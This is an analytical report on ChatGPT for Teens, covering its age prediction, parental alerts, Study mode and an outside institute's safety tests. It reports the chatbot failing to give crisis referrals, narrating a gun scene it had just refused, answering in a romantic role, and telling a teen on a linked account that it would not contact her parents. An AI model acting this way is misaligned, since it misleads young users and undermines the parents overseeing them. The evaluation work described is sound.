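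The largest case, brought against Meta by state attorneys general, went to trial on 18 August, the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. It ended without a verdict eight days later, when Meta agreed to pay 47 states up to $17 billion, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The judge signed the agreement the same day, giving Meta six months to change its products (PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026)). An independent auditor will check that Meta complies and will have access to relevant company data, systems, records and staff, but not to legally privileged material.

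These cases have some bearing on OpenAI's claim that AI is not social media. Google used a similar defence in Los Angeles, describing YouTube as a "streaming platform, not a social media site", but the jury still found Google negligent. Meta argued that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", much as OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT. Either argument could be correct in a particular case, but a jury that thinks a company designed its product carelessly may not care much whether the product is social media.

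### Is OpenAI following the "same old playbook"?

Golin made this charge on 8 April in Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026). He was responding to an earlier OpenAI policy document, three months before the July post. He said that Altman, like Mark Zuckerberg before him, was offering "only half-measures in an attempt to quiet public outrage". He added that other big technology companies had broken their promises to protect children, and he told OpenAI to "get out of the way" of state legislation.

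The dates give Golin some support. OpenAI announced parental controls on the day the Raines sued. It announced its plans for a teen version on 16 September 2025, the day of a Senate hearing on the harm done by chatbots, and Golin called that "a cynical attempt to undermine" the hearing. It is hard to know whether OpenAI chose the date to undermine the hearing, because a company facing one also has an honest reason to explain what it is doing about the problem.

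OpenAI's support for regulation is the best evidence against the charge, because a company that wanted only good publicity would have little reason to ask for independent audits. In May 2026 OpenAI endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in Congress to protect minors online. In its June principles it called for annual risk assessments, independent audits and laws that let governments check whether companies comply. In August it backed California's SB 1119, which requires audits. Lehane said in Paris that decisions about children and AI should ultimately go through the democratic process.

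Golin welcomed OpenAI's endorsement as a sign of the bill's momentum, but said it did nothing about the threats that OpenAI's own products pose to children (Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI's Endorsement of KOSA* (2026)). He added that companies the bill would affect were still spending millions on lobbying to avoid accountability, but did not say how much of that was OpenAI's. Demand Progress makes a similar accusation against "the people behind" OpenAI and other companies, rather than against the companies themselves. After ChatGPT for Teens launched, Golin told Engadget that some of the changes looked like a step in the right direction, but there was still "no accountability mechanism".

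The word "playbook" seems too strong for a company that supports audits, default protections and government enforcement. But Golin is right that OpenAI's commitments to teenagers are still mostly promises it can change. OpenAI could also support audits and still want fewer lawsuits, and one late amendment to SB 1119 narrowed families' ability to sue. Lawsuits matter because it took them to get an auditor inside Meta.

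OpenAI could appoint an independent auditor now, without waiting for a law or a court order. It could accept terms like those Meta accepted and let the auditor publish how often age prediction and parental alerts fail. That would answer Golin's criticism much better than endorsing another bill.

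## How do the safeguards work?

All of OpenAI's protections for teenagers on ChatGPT depend on first recognising that a user is a teenager. The model is then supposed to follow stricter rules in its replies, and ChatGPT reminds the teenager to take breaks and do their own homework. A parent gets alerts only if the parent and teenager also link their accounts.

Much of this already existed in July 2026. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, it added mostly rules and reminders.

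| Safeguard | In place by the end of July 2026 | Added with ChatGPT for Teens |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Stated age and age prediction | An introduction to the teen features |
| Model behaviour | Under-18 Model Spec and limits on sensitive content | Stricter rules on romantic language and claims to have feelings |
| Parents | Linked accounts, Quiet Hours, alerts about self-harm and bans for violence | Alerts about eating disorders, live from 10 September |
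| Habits | Break reminders | A reminder after 90 minutes of use within three hours, and warnings about uploading sensitive images |
| Learning | Study mode, which parents could turn on by default | Study Hours and homework reminders |

### How OpenAI decides who is a teenager

A 15-year-old who enters her real birth date goes straight into ChatGPT for Teens. If she claims to be 19, she gets an adult account, and OpenAI has to rely on age prediction to detect that she is a minor. OpenAI started rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026 and planned to extend it to the EU some weeks later (Panzer, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, 2026).

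OpenAI says its age-prediction software considers how long an account has existed, when the user is usually active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. Its help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also includes the general topics a user discusses among these signals. Repeated questions about quadratic equations on weekday afternoons would presumably suggest a younger user, though they could also come from a maths tutor. OpenAI does not explain how much each signal counts.

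Predicting a user's age can take up to two weeks. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of simply accepting the age a user states. Until then, the user gets some extra content protections, but weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens.

Fowler (2026) objected in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that even seven days is a long time for a child to spend in the adult version. Fowler, of the Youth AI Safety Institute, wants OpenAI to identify teenagers much faster or check ages more strictly before letting people in.

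The wait also seems to fall short of an earlier promise. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that if it was not confident about someone's age or had incomplete information, it would "default to an U18 experience" (the under-18 version). OpenAI knows least about new accounts, yet new users who claim to be adults get only the weaker protections.

OpenAI has a good reason not to reclassify an account because of one message. A father might type "I'm 13" to see how ChatGPT would answer his daughter, and a novelist might write in a child's voice. These cases justify delaying the final decision, but OpenAI could still apply the full teen protections while it waits. New adult users would then have to accept two weeks of restrictions or prove their age.

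### False positives and false negatives

Age prediction can misclassify a teenager as an adult (a false negative) or an adult as a teenager (a false positive). OpenAI can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100,000 people register as adults but 5,000 of them are under 18. On a narrow setting, the system catches 80% of the teenagers and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It misses 1,000 teenagers and restricts 4,750 adults, so more than half of the accounts it flags belong to adults. On a broader setting, it catches 95% of the teenagers but wrongly flags 15% of the adults, so it misses only 250 teenagers but restricts 14,250 adults.

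I would expect most parents to prefer the broader setting, and there is a practical argument for it too.

An adult who is put in teen mode by mistake will probably notice and complain, but OpenAI is unlikely to hear from a 15-year-old who has the adult account she wanted.

OpenAI has not published either error rate, as Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media pointed out to Engadget in August. He said the system "doesn't detect anywhere near 100 percent of teens" and cited press reports that OpenAI held back erotica because age estimation missed too many teenagers, but he gave no percentage. Without the rates, outsiders cannot tell which of the two invented settings ChatGPT resembles more.

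### Correcting a wrong age

If OpenAI has moved an adult into teen mode, she can verify her age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age prediction. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account. So if a 15-year-old persuaded an older brother to take the selfie in her place, age prediction could not later identify her as a minor.

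The news site Biometric Update objected that OpenAI promoted the selfie check as "fast" and "simple" without plainly calling it age verification, biometrics or facial recognition. OpenAI calls it age verification on its current help page and explains that users photograph their faces, which answers most of the complaint.

The opposite mistake, treating a teenager as an adult, is harder to correct. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says the company is gradually introducing automatic moves to adult accounts for users it identifies as 18. The user and any linked parent get about a week's notice. If the user is really 16, only they can stop the move, by verifying their age. OpenAI suggests that the parent talk to their teenager about it.

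This rule is strange for a safety feature because it relies on a 16-year-old submitting a selfie or ID to keep restrictions she may dislike. A better rule would pause the move whenever a linked parent objects.

### What the Under-18 Model Spec asks of ChatGPT

The Under-18 Model Spec takes effect only when OpenAI applies it through training and through what the Youth AI Safety Institute describes as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as messages that suggest self-harm.

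These are the main rules, taken from OpenAI's announcements and help pages and from passages of the updated Spec that the Institute quoted:

- **Self-harm:** ChatGPT should take extra care, offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to get help offline. If the danger is imminent, it should urge her to contact emergency services or a crisis line.
- **Violence:** It should limit graphic violence and gore, and should not take part in first-person violent roleplay, even if the scene is not graphic.
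- **Body image:** It should limit content that promotes extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting or body shaming.
- **Romance:** It should not use romantic language or take part in sexual roleplay. Axios reported that the August rules also bar terms of endearment.
- **Feelings:** It should not claim to be conscious, suggest that it has personal feelings for the teenager, start calling itself her friend or imply that it has a body.
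- **Secrets:** It should not help her hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver.

The roleplay rules restrict what ChatGPT acts out more than what it discusses. For example, ChatGPT should not play the murderer in *Macbeth*, but it can presumably still help a drama student analyse the play's murders.

OpenAI applies one set of rules to everyone from 13 to 17, and the Institute detected no meaningful difference between accounts for 13- and 17-year-olds. OpenAI published the first version of the rules with a statement from Arthur Evans, the head of the American Psychological Association, who urged AI developers to be more protective of younger users. OpenAI could follow his advice by writing separate rules for 13- to 15-year-olds, but it would then need to estimate ages more precisely.

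Torney and Radesky also saw a problem in letting teenagers adjust ChatGPT's tone, including how warm, friendly and enthusiastic it is. They argued that a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally even if the model says it has no feelings. OpenAI maintains that these options make ChatGPT feel personal "without blurring the line" between a tool and a human relationship. But a warmth setting changes what the Spec is meant to control, although OpenAI's claim may be true of the accent colours it also offers.

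Memory also makes ChatGPT more personal. Because it is on by default, Bouffard objected that limiting it required parental controls, according to So. OpenAI could instead have ChatGPT retain signs of danger for safety purposes and leave other memories off until a teenager turns them on for a project.

### What a linked parent can change

OpenAI lets a parent link to several teenagers but lets each teenager link to only one parent. If a teenager's parents are separated, one of them will get no alerts.

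The parent can turn off voice conversations, image generation, memory and the use of the teenager's chats to train OpenAI's models. The parent can also turn off Health, which can connect to a teenager's health data, and some of the ways of going online in ChatGPT Work, a mode that can run code and browse websites. These features are generally on at first, while Study Hours, Quiet Hours and the setting that makes Study mode the default are off. A parent who links the accounts and changes nothing will therefore get alerts but set no time limits.

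The sensitive content filter is also on by default. Teenagers cannot turn it off, but their parents may be able to. Turning it off leaves the other teen protections in place.

A parent can schedule several periods of Quiet Hours, such as dinner and overnight. However, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that a teenager can get around the restriction by changing the time zone on her device. It recommends that OpenAI enforce the parent's schedule regardless of the device's clock.

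If a teenager unlinks the accounts, OpenAI tells the parent but stops sending alerts. This is a serious weakness, since a teenager whose condition is getting worse may be especially keen to avoid an alert. Linking is also voluntary, and all three experts Engadget interviewed about the August launch considered the need to link accounts a flaw.

O'Leary said the idea of the teen version was to "make sure that this is safe, even if you don't use parental controls", according to WCCB Charlotte. However, OpenAI has no parent to alert if a teenager's account isn't linked to a parent's. When Engadget asked about alerts for eating disorders, the company did not clarify what it would do if it flagged an unlinked account.

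Still, some teenagers need to be able to unlink. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis who supports the eating-disorder alerts, acknowledged that some parents are unhelpful or may contribute to the problem. A girl with a violent father could be in more danger if he received an alert. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature for adults already notifies a person of their choice about a serious risk of suicide. A version for teenagers could let her choose an aunt or a school counsellor.

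### How an alert reaches a parent

Suppose a 15-year-old with a linked account tells ChatGPT that she wants to hurt herself. Software is supposed to flag the message for review by a small team of specially trained people. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts her parent by email, text message and push notification, unless the parent has opted out. The one-hour target that Jonas gave Engadget starts when she sends the message, so it has to cover both detection and review. Newly linked accounts are an exception because OpenAI may not be able to send alerts for the first few hours.

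Human reviewers can prevent false alarms, but they never see the messages that the software misses. Torney asked whether people should trust the classifiers that choose what the reviewers see. OpenAI has said it would rather alert a parent when there is no real danger than stay silent. That is sensible when a teenager may be suicidal, provided the alert helps. Josh Golin of Fairplay argued that OpenAI should first have tested the alerts on a smaller group to check whether they were accurate and led to better outcomes for teenagers.

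Parents learn very little from the alert. The Youth AI Safety Institute received one saying that OpenAI had "recently detected a prompt from your child" that might relate to suicide or self-harm. It did not quote the conversation or say when the message was sent. OpenAI withholds transcripts to protect teenagers' privacy, but the time of a message would reveal almost nothing about what the teenager wrote. If every alert arrived within an hour, a parent could guess the time, so omitting it does the most harm when an alert is late.

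Deciding when to send an alert is harder for eating disorders. Fitzsimmons-Craft cited a 2023 analysis in which 22% of children and adolescents screened positive for disordered eating. If OpenAI alerted a parent in every such case, more than one in five linked families could receive an alert. Engadget asked for examples of conversations that would trigger one, but OpenAI said only that any sign of possible "serious self-harm" could do so. Its help page now refers to behaviours that may be associated with disordered eating and could signal a health concern, but parents still can't tell exactly what would trigger an alert.

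OpenAI originally notified parents about violence only when it banned their teenager. It is now gradually adding notices for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends a teenager's account over a serious concern about harm to others. Parents can then learn of a problem before it leads to a ban. But only typed conversations in the ordinary chat mode can trigger these two measures, so a teenager who described a violent plan in voice mode would not trigger them.

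### Break reminders and Study mode

Since August, ChatGPT is supposed to remind teenagers to take a break after they have used it for 90 minutes within a three-hour period, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Teenagers can ignore the reminder. OpenAI said in July that the reminders should help young people build balanced habits while leaving them free to use AI for learning and creativity. Golin would prefer a default time limit that parents can change.

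Study mode also guides teenagers without forcing them. If a student asks it to solve 3x + 5 = 20, it might ask what she would do first to get x on its own. She can turn it on in her settings or type "@study" before a message. She or her parent can also schedule Study Hours, when new chats start in Study mode. If Study mode is off and she seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, a homework reminder suggests switching to it.

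During Study Hours, ChatGPT automatically adds "@study" to a teenager's messages. The Institute found that she can delete it once in a chat and get ordinary answers from then on. In Study mode, a pop-up may offer a "Show me the answer" option. Study Hours do not cover chats inside projects or GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT).

OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately let teenagers leave Study mode during Study Hours, after consulting teenagers and education experts. This is reasonable in some ways, because a student who has finished a problem may want to check her answer, and a strict lock might send her to another chatbot. But Quiet Hours do block access, so parents could easily expect Study Hours to be as strict. OpenAI could let parents choose a locked version, or it could tell them how often their child left Study mode, without the chats themselves.

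Torney and Radesky objected that the study tools sometimes leave young learners to choose between getting an answer and working through the problem. The trial in Turkey that best supports giving hints instead of finished answers used a chatbot that could only give hints, so its results may not apply to Study mode, which a student can leave with one click.

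## What did outside testers find, and how does OpenAI reply?

On 7 October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, gave ChatGPT its worst rating, Unacceptable Risk, for everyone under 18. Its testers found that ChatGPT usually refused dangerous or sexual requests from teen accounts, but too often failed to direct teenagers in crisis to professional help. Parental alerts, break reminders and age prediction also worked less well than a parent would expect. OpenAI says the tests do not reflect how its safeguards work in practice. Its reply is reasonable for some of the findings on alerts and age prediction, but much weaker on crisis referrals.

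### How the Institute tested ChatGPT

The Youth AI Safety Institute sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and half after it. The first round ran from 13 July to 17 August, so it covers the product available when OpenAI published its case for access on 16 July. The second ran from 25 August to 28 September, on accounts the testers had confirmed were in the new teen mode. Most accounts had a stated age between 13 and 17, and the testers generally kept OpenAI's default settings.

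The most important part of the assessment used 390 prompts about mental health. Before seeing ChatGPT's replies, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of these prompts called for a crisis referral, meaning a hotline, a named kind of professional or another medical resource. Deciding in advance meant nobody could adjust the standard to suit the results. The testers recorded separately whether each reply encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult, which did not count as a referral.

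The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) gave ChatGPT the worst rating on two of eight principles, keeping children safe and putting people first (which includes keeping parents informed). It rated ChatGPT High Risk on four others and Moderate Risk on fairness and trustworthiness. The overall rating is a judgement about how severe and how likely each harm is, not an average score, so a reader could accept every figure below and still think "unacceptable" too strong or too weak.

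### Did ChatGPT send teenagers in crisis to get help?

The Institute ran the 201 prompts on linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after the launch.

| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis referral of any kind | 77% | 74% |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A named kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
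| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Advice to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT gave no crisis referral for about 46 of the 201 prompts before the launch and about 52 (26%) after it. The Institute expects a success rate of at least 95% on each of the most severe harms it tests for, which would allow about ten misses if applied to all 201 prompts. So ChatGPT was already far below that standard before the launch, in the weeks when OpenAI was arguing that teenagers should have access with safeguards.

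The six extra misses could easily be chance, since a chatbot can answer the same message differently on different days. The drop in hotline mentions, from about 66 replies to 46, is less likely to be chance. A rough calculation that treats the two rounds as separate samples suggests the drop is slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

The increase in advice to tell an adult makes the missing referrals look less serious. Only about 12 of the 201 replies after the launch left this advice out, so at least 40 of the 52 replies without a referral must have included it. Telling a parent is often the best thing a 13-year-old can do. But it is little use to a girl whose father is the problem or a boy who is alone at 3 a.m., and these teenagers most need a phone number.

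#### Large differences between topics

The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression, from 44% to zero for other mood problems, from 25% to zero for mania, and from 64% to 32% for psychosis. Drops this steep look more like a change in when ChatGPT offers a hotline than like chance. Such a change could be sensible, because many depressed teenagers need a doctor's appointment more than a crisis line, but across the 201 prompts ChatGPT also named a professional less often.

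ChatGPT did better on suicide and self-harm prompts. It named a hotline in 77% of replies, down from 88%, and gave some kind of referral in 88% of replies in both rounds. About one in eight replies still had no referral, on the subject where missing one could lead to a death. ChatGPT never named a hotline for eating disorders, although referrals of any kind rose from 78% to 83%. For substance use, hotline mentions rose from 4% to 58%.

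ChatGPT also gave crisis referrals when they weren't needed. The psychiatrists judged that none of 30 prompts about ADHD needed one, but ChatGPT gave one in response to 27 of them. A teenager who gets crisis referrals whenever she mentions trouble concentrating may stop reading them.

#### Shorter replies and fewer questions

Replies after the launch were about half as long, which the Institute welcomed, but they were harder to read. On the same mental health prompts, the average reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. Reading-level formulas depend on the length of words and sentences, so a few medical terms can raise the score of a short reply. But some of those terms were hard, such as "phantosmia" (smelling something that is not there), which a 13-year-old may not know.

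The loss of safety questions seems more serious. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often one that checked whether the teenager was in immediate physical danger. Afterwards, only 13% contained a question. Doctors ask such questions because the answers determine what to do next. For example, a teenager who has already taken something needs different advice from one who is thinking about it.

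Ordinary product messages interrupted two long conversations about mental health crises. In one, a tester describing symptoms of psychosis got a prompt to choose between two versions of a reply. In the other, a request for an App Store rating appeared an hour into a conversation about disordered eating. OpenAI could presumably fix this quickly by switching off such requests whenever its software detects a sensitive topic.

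#### OpenAI's figures on hotlines

OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger-scale data shows an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s during the same period. This could be true without contradicting the test, because OpenAI described how many hotlines teenagers saw, while the Institute measured how often a hotline appeared when psychiatrists thought the message called for a referral. The number displayed would rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT, or if ChatGPT showed hotlines to more teenagers who did not need them.

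The overall result also depends on the mix of topics. Suppose teenagers send 100 worrying messages, 40 about depression and 60 about drugs or alcohol. At the rates in the test, hotline mentions would rise from about 28 before the launch to 36 after it. If those two numbers were swapped, mentions would fall from about 39 to 25. So OpenAI's data could show a real improvement for teenagers as a whole while depressed teenagers get less help than before.

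OpenAI's reply therefore does not answer the finding that about 52 prompts got no referral. To answer it, OpenAI would need to show how often ChatGPT gives a referral to the teenagers who need one.

### What held up

ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romatic or sexual roleplay, before and after the launch. According to the Institute, it also generally did not give methods of self-harm or plans for restrictive eating. Its advice on friendships, family conflict, coming out and puberty was mostly suitable for teenagers, and the hotlines it did name were current.

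The clinical reviewers thought much of what ChatGPT wrote in a crisis was sound, and sometimes better than before. In one series of prompts about an eating disorder, it refused to help a 13-year-old hide her behaviour from her mother, recognised signs of physical danger, and repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician.

Some of the boundaries were weaker than they first appeared. When testers didn't ask for romance but wrote to ChatGPT as if it were already their boyfriend or girlfriend, it sometimes answered in that role. It also refused to act out a scene with a gun and then narrated it in the next sentence, which breaks the Under-18 Model Spec's rule on violent roleplay.

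In another conversation, a tester described symptoms of psychosis and then said it was a joke. ChatGPT recommended talking to an adult but agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory. People should usually be able to delete what a chatbot remembers about them. But OpenAI defends memory as a way to notice worrying patterns, and ChatGPT can hardly do that if a teenager can erase the pattern by retracting what they said.

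### Why did parents receive so few alerts?

The Institute tested parental alerts in two ways. In the first, testers created more than a dozen free accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and wrote as one of four invented teenagers dealing with suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit almost from the start. None of the parents' accounts received an alert.

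OpenAI's main objection to this test is that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete" (ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026)). The company told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before it can send alerts. A representative said OpenAI uses this time to confirm the parent's identity, to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult or "a bad actor" (Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026)).

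Those checks are worth a short delay, and the delay would explain the silence on accounts that the testers had only just linked. But when the Institute reviewed its records, it found that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours, which OpenAI's reply does not explain. The Institute did not say how many there were, or whether the three hours had passed before the conversation started. If they had not, the delay could still explain the silence on those accounts. So this evidence is weaker than it first looked, but OpenAI has not fully explained it.

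OpenAI's explanation also raises another problem, because alerts don't start as soon as a parent links accounts. A mother who finds something alarming in her daughter's room may well link their accounts that evening, and she will assume that the alerts are working. OpenAI has since added the wait to a help article, but few parents will read it that night. A notice on the parent's screen, followed by a message when alerts become active, would be much more useful.

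#### Accounts with a longer history

The second test used accounts that had been running for longer, so a delay of a few hours in linking them matters much less. Before the launch, the testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from one linked account registered to a 13-year-old. They received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. Slow linking might explain the three-hour delay, but it is a poor explanation for the three-day delay.

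After the launch, the testers sent 450 prompts from a different account and again received two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating. Tech Times UK put the ratio of alerts to prompts in its headline, which makes the system look worse than it was. The prompts covered many conditions, including some for which OpenAI has never promised alerts, and parents wouldn't want a separate email about every message. Both alerts arrived within an hour of testing on those topics, as OpenAI has promised.

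More worryingly, neither alert was repeated, even though conversations about the same subjects continued. A father who accepted his son's explanation that the alert was a misunderstanding would not learn that the conversations had continued.

The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on how much sensitive history an account has built up, not on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could describe a crisis for the first time without her parents hearing about it. The Institute may be right, but its test can't establish this, because the older accounts had also been linked for longer. One of the alert emails also came from testing on 28 August, only three days after the second round began, so that account did not have weeks of history unless the testers had used it earlier.

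Testers could separate the two explanations by linking a dozen new accounts, leaving them unused for two days, and then holding the same conversations. If the alerts arrived, OpenAI would be largely right about the first test, but if they did not, slow linking could not be the reason.

OpenAI also needs to fix what ChatGPT tells teenagers about alerts. On a linked account with alerts turned on, it told a tester writing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents. This may be literally true, since OpenAI's staff send the alerts, not the chatbot. But a teenager is unlikely to see the difference, and she may not confide in anyone the next time if her mother then gets an email.

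The Institute also compared ChatGPT with AI mental health apps made for teenagers, where similar messages led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. It accepted that some difference is reasonable because ChatGPT is a much larger, global product. A mental health app can also expect such messages, while OpenAI has to find them among vast numbers of chats about other things, so a slower alert may be excusable, though failing to send one is not.

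### Homework and breaks

When testers wanted to learn and did not ask for the answer, ChatGPT's study mode typically guided them through the problem. But they could get around it in every setup they tried. OpenAI told Fried that the exits are intentional, which addresses the claim that they are a loophole but not the concern that parents will expect Study Hours to be stricter.

The tests with Study mode off are more awkward for OpenAI, because ChatGPT did more of the homework after the launch, when OpenAI was presenting it as a better tool for learning. The Institute gave ChatGPT 40 tasks from a maths problem set or a history writing assignment on each of two accounts, registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Before the launch, ChatGPT did about 80% of the work. Afterwards, it did the work in all 80 runs, although a reminder suggesting Study mode appeared in 91% of them.

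The testers were trying to get the work done, so their results show what a determined student can get, not how most students behave. The reminder could still do a lot of good if a third of real students accept it and switch to Study mode. OpenAI can measure that share and should publish it. Brian X. Chen also tried the teen mode and found that it still does a user's homework (The Star's *Why my conversations with 'ChatGPT for Teens' made me very worried* (2026)).

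The testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions in which they sent close to 400 prompts across several chats. Under OpenAI's 90-minute rule, those sessions should have produced at least one. The Institute suspects that ChatGPT measures the length of each chat instead of the total time. If so, a teenager could unintentionally avoid reminders all evening by starting a new chat for each subject.

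Another possible explanation is that the reminders were not yet working on those accounts, since OpenAI released some features more than four weeks after announcing them. That would not excuse the result, because OpenAI did not tell parents which protections were live. Its replies to Fried and ABC News did not address break reminders.

### Would age prediction have caught the testers eventually?

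To test age prediction, the Institute used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. For seven days, the testers wrote as young teenagers, sending about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as middle-school homework, summer camp and needing a ride from a parent. They also said they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

OpenAI replies that a prediction can take two weeks, which is a good answer here because the testers stopped after one. The unusual way they used the software may also have made the prediction less accurate. They sent a thousand prompts in a week, or more than 140 a day, which few real 13-year-olds would do. But they also gave far more obvious clues about age than a teenager who wanted to keep an adult account would.

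OpenAI says users get extra protection during the wait, but this is harder to confirm because the Institute saw no change in the safeguards. Both accounts could be true if the extra protections are slight or apply only to subjects the testers did not raise. OpenAI could settle this by listing the protections.

The replies that acknowledged the tester's age could also mislead parents. ChatGPT can use a teenager's age in conversation while OpenAI's software still treats him as an adult. A parent who sees it tell her son that something is suitable for a 13-year-old will naturally think the teen protections are on, even when they are not.

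### How far can the results be trusted?

OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the July and September rounds of testing, so the test can't show that ChatGPT for Teens caused the fall in hotline mentions. The Institute acknowledges this, but makes a stronger claim in its summary, where it says that some protections "got worse with the new Teen mode". The more important finding is how often ChatGPT failed to give a referral in each round, and that finding holds whatever caused the fall.

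The Institute did not check how closely its raters agreed with each other. This matters little for most of the crisis figures, because two people will rarely disagree about whether a reply contains a hotline. It matters more for judgements about whether a reply sounds like a friend or gives clinically sound advice.

All the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, so the results may not hold in other countries. The testers also did not try voice mode, image generation, group chats or tone settings.

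The test accounts also had memory on, and a single account sent hundreds of messages about a dozen or more conditions, so ChatGPT may have answered later prompts differently because of the earlier ones. Hardly any real teenager has a history like that. The figures measure how ChatGPT handled a demanding set of messages, so they do not show how many teenagers get a bad reply in an ordinary week.

Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose products it tests, according to ABC News. Its ties to OpenAI do not seem to have softened the verdict, but an advocacy group has an interest in alarming results because they draw attention to its cause. OpenAI saw a draft, and the Institute made corrections it thought were justified, but OpenAI had no say over the findings.

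The Institute does not seem to have started out hostile to the idea. Before testing the teen mode, Torney and Radesky wrote that separate, age-appropriate versions for minors were "the right direction". Tom Siegel, who runs the Institute, told Fried that what OpenAI announced could still lead the industry, but that the engineering did not yet match the marketing.

### Is ChatGPT safer than it was in 2025?

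ChatGPT is probably safer than it was in 2025 when a teenager asks for something dangerous. In August 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against harmful content online, posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT usually warned them about risky behaviour, but it also wrote suicide letters to family and friends, and detailed plans for drug use, restrictive diets or self-injury, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI replied that it was still working on how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations and was focused on "getting these kinds of scenarios right" (PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs alcohol and suicide*). The 2026 testers found that ChatGPT generally did not provide this kind of help, though they used different prompts, so the comparison is rough.

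Outside testers have found less sign that chatbots are getting better at recognising when a teenager needs help. Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT High Risk in October 2025, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls, and advised teenagers not to use it for mental health advice. A month later, Common Sense Media and a mental health laboratory at Stanford Medicine tested ChatGPT and three rival chatbots. Common Sense Media (2025) reported that the chatbots handled explicit talk of suicide and self-harm better than before, but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people. The Institute has since changed its methods and warns against treating its assessments as a direct measure of progress, but the pattern of firm refusals and unreliable referrals is much the same.

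OpenAI also objected to the November test. It said the assessment did not reflect its safeguards for sensitive conversations, including crisis hotlines, break reminders and parental notifications, according to Education Week (2025). The 2026 assessment examined all three and found problems with each, so it is not enough for OpenAI to reply this time that the testers overlooked its safeguards.

FOSI, the online safety group that OpenAI joined this year, also tested the parental controls with a simulated teen account. Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls* reports that some safeguards worked as intended, but raises concerns about age checks, delayed enforcement, risky content and purchases made inside a chat. These findings support the Institute's doubts about age and timing, although FOSI, like the Institute, has a tie to OpenAI.

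### What could OpenAI's own evaluations add?

One doubt about the October assessment is whether the model itself had become less likely to refer teenagers for help. The under-18 evaluations that OpenAI promised in August for its system cards could help answer this if OpenAI ran the same cases on the models it was using in July and September. If the scores were the same, the new teen settings would be the more likely cause of the drop in referrals.

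OpenAI can't answer the findings on alerts, break reminders, Study Hours or age prediction with these evaluations, because those features depend on software around the model. The Institute credited OpenAI for promising the evaluations but complained that the company had published no safety data for individual features. It wants OpenAI to share its internal assessments and let outside researchers test products before and after release.

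OpenAI could settle the argument about hotlines with data it already has. It could take a random sample of messages that teen accounts sent in July and September, remove the names, and ask outside psychiatrists to mark those that called for a crisis referral. It could then publish how many of the marked messages got one, for each topic and month.

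## Should teens be kept off chatbots until the safeguards are proven?

In September and October 2026, the governors of California and New York signed laws that let teenagers keep using general-purpose chatbots but restrict how the chatbots treat them. Some of OpenAI's critics want to go further and keep teens off ChatGPT until it is safer. OpenAI replies that teenagers who are shut out will use something worse. Some probably will, but nobody seems to know how many. The argument is also much stronger against a ban by one company than against a law covering every chatbot.

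### Between open access and a ban

OpenAI allows users aged 13 and over and applies its teen protections by default. Anthropic allows only adults, but Semafor reports that its age check relies on the birth date a user enters, so the rule mainly excludes teenagers who enter their real one.

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, took a position between the two. In October 2025 it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat, which it considered risky, by 25 November. They could still use its characters in other ways, such as making stories and videos.

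Fried reported in October 2026 that Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep teens off ChatGPT after the group's testers gave it their worst rating. Tom Siegel, who runs the testing institute, called the technology "very early on and still quite buggy". Bugs can be fixed, so better test results could presumably change his mind.

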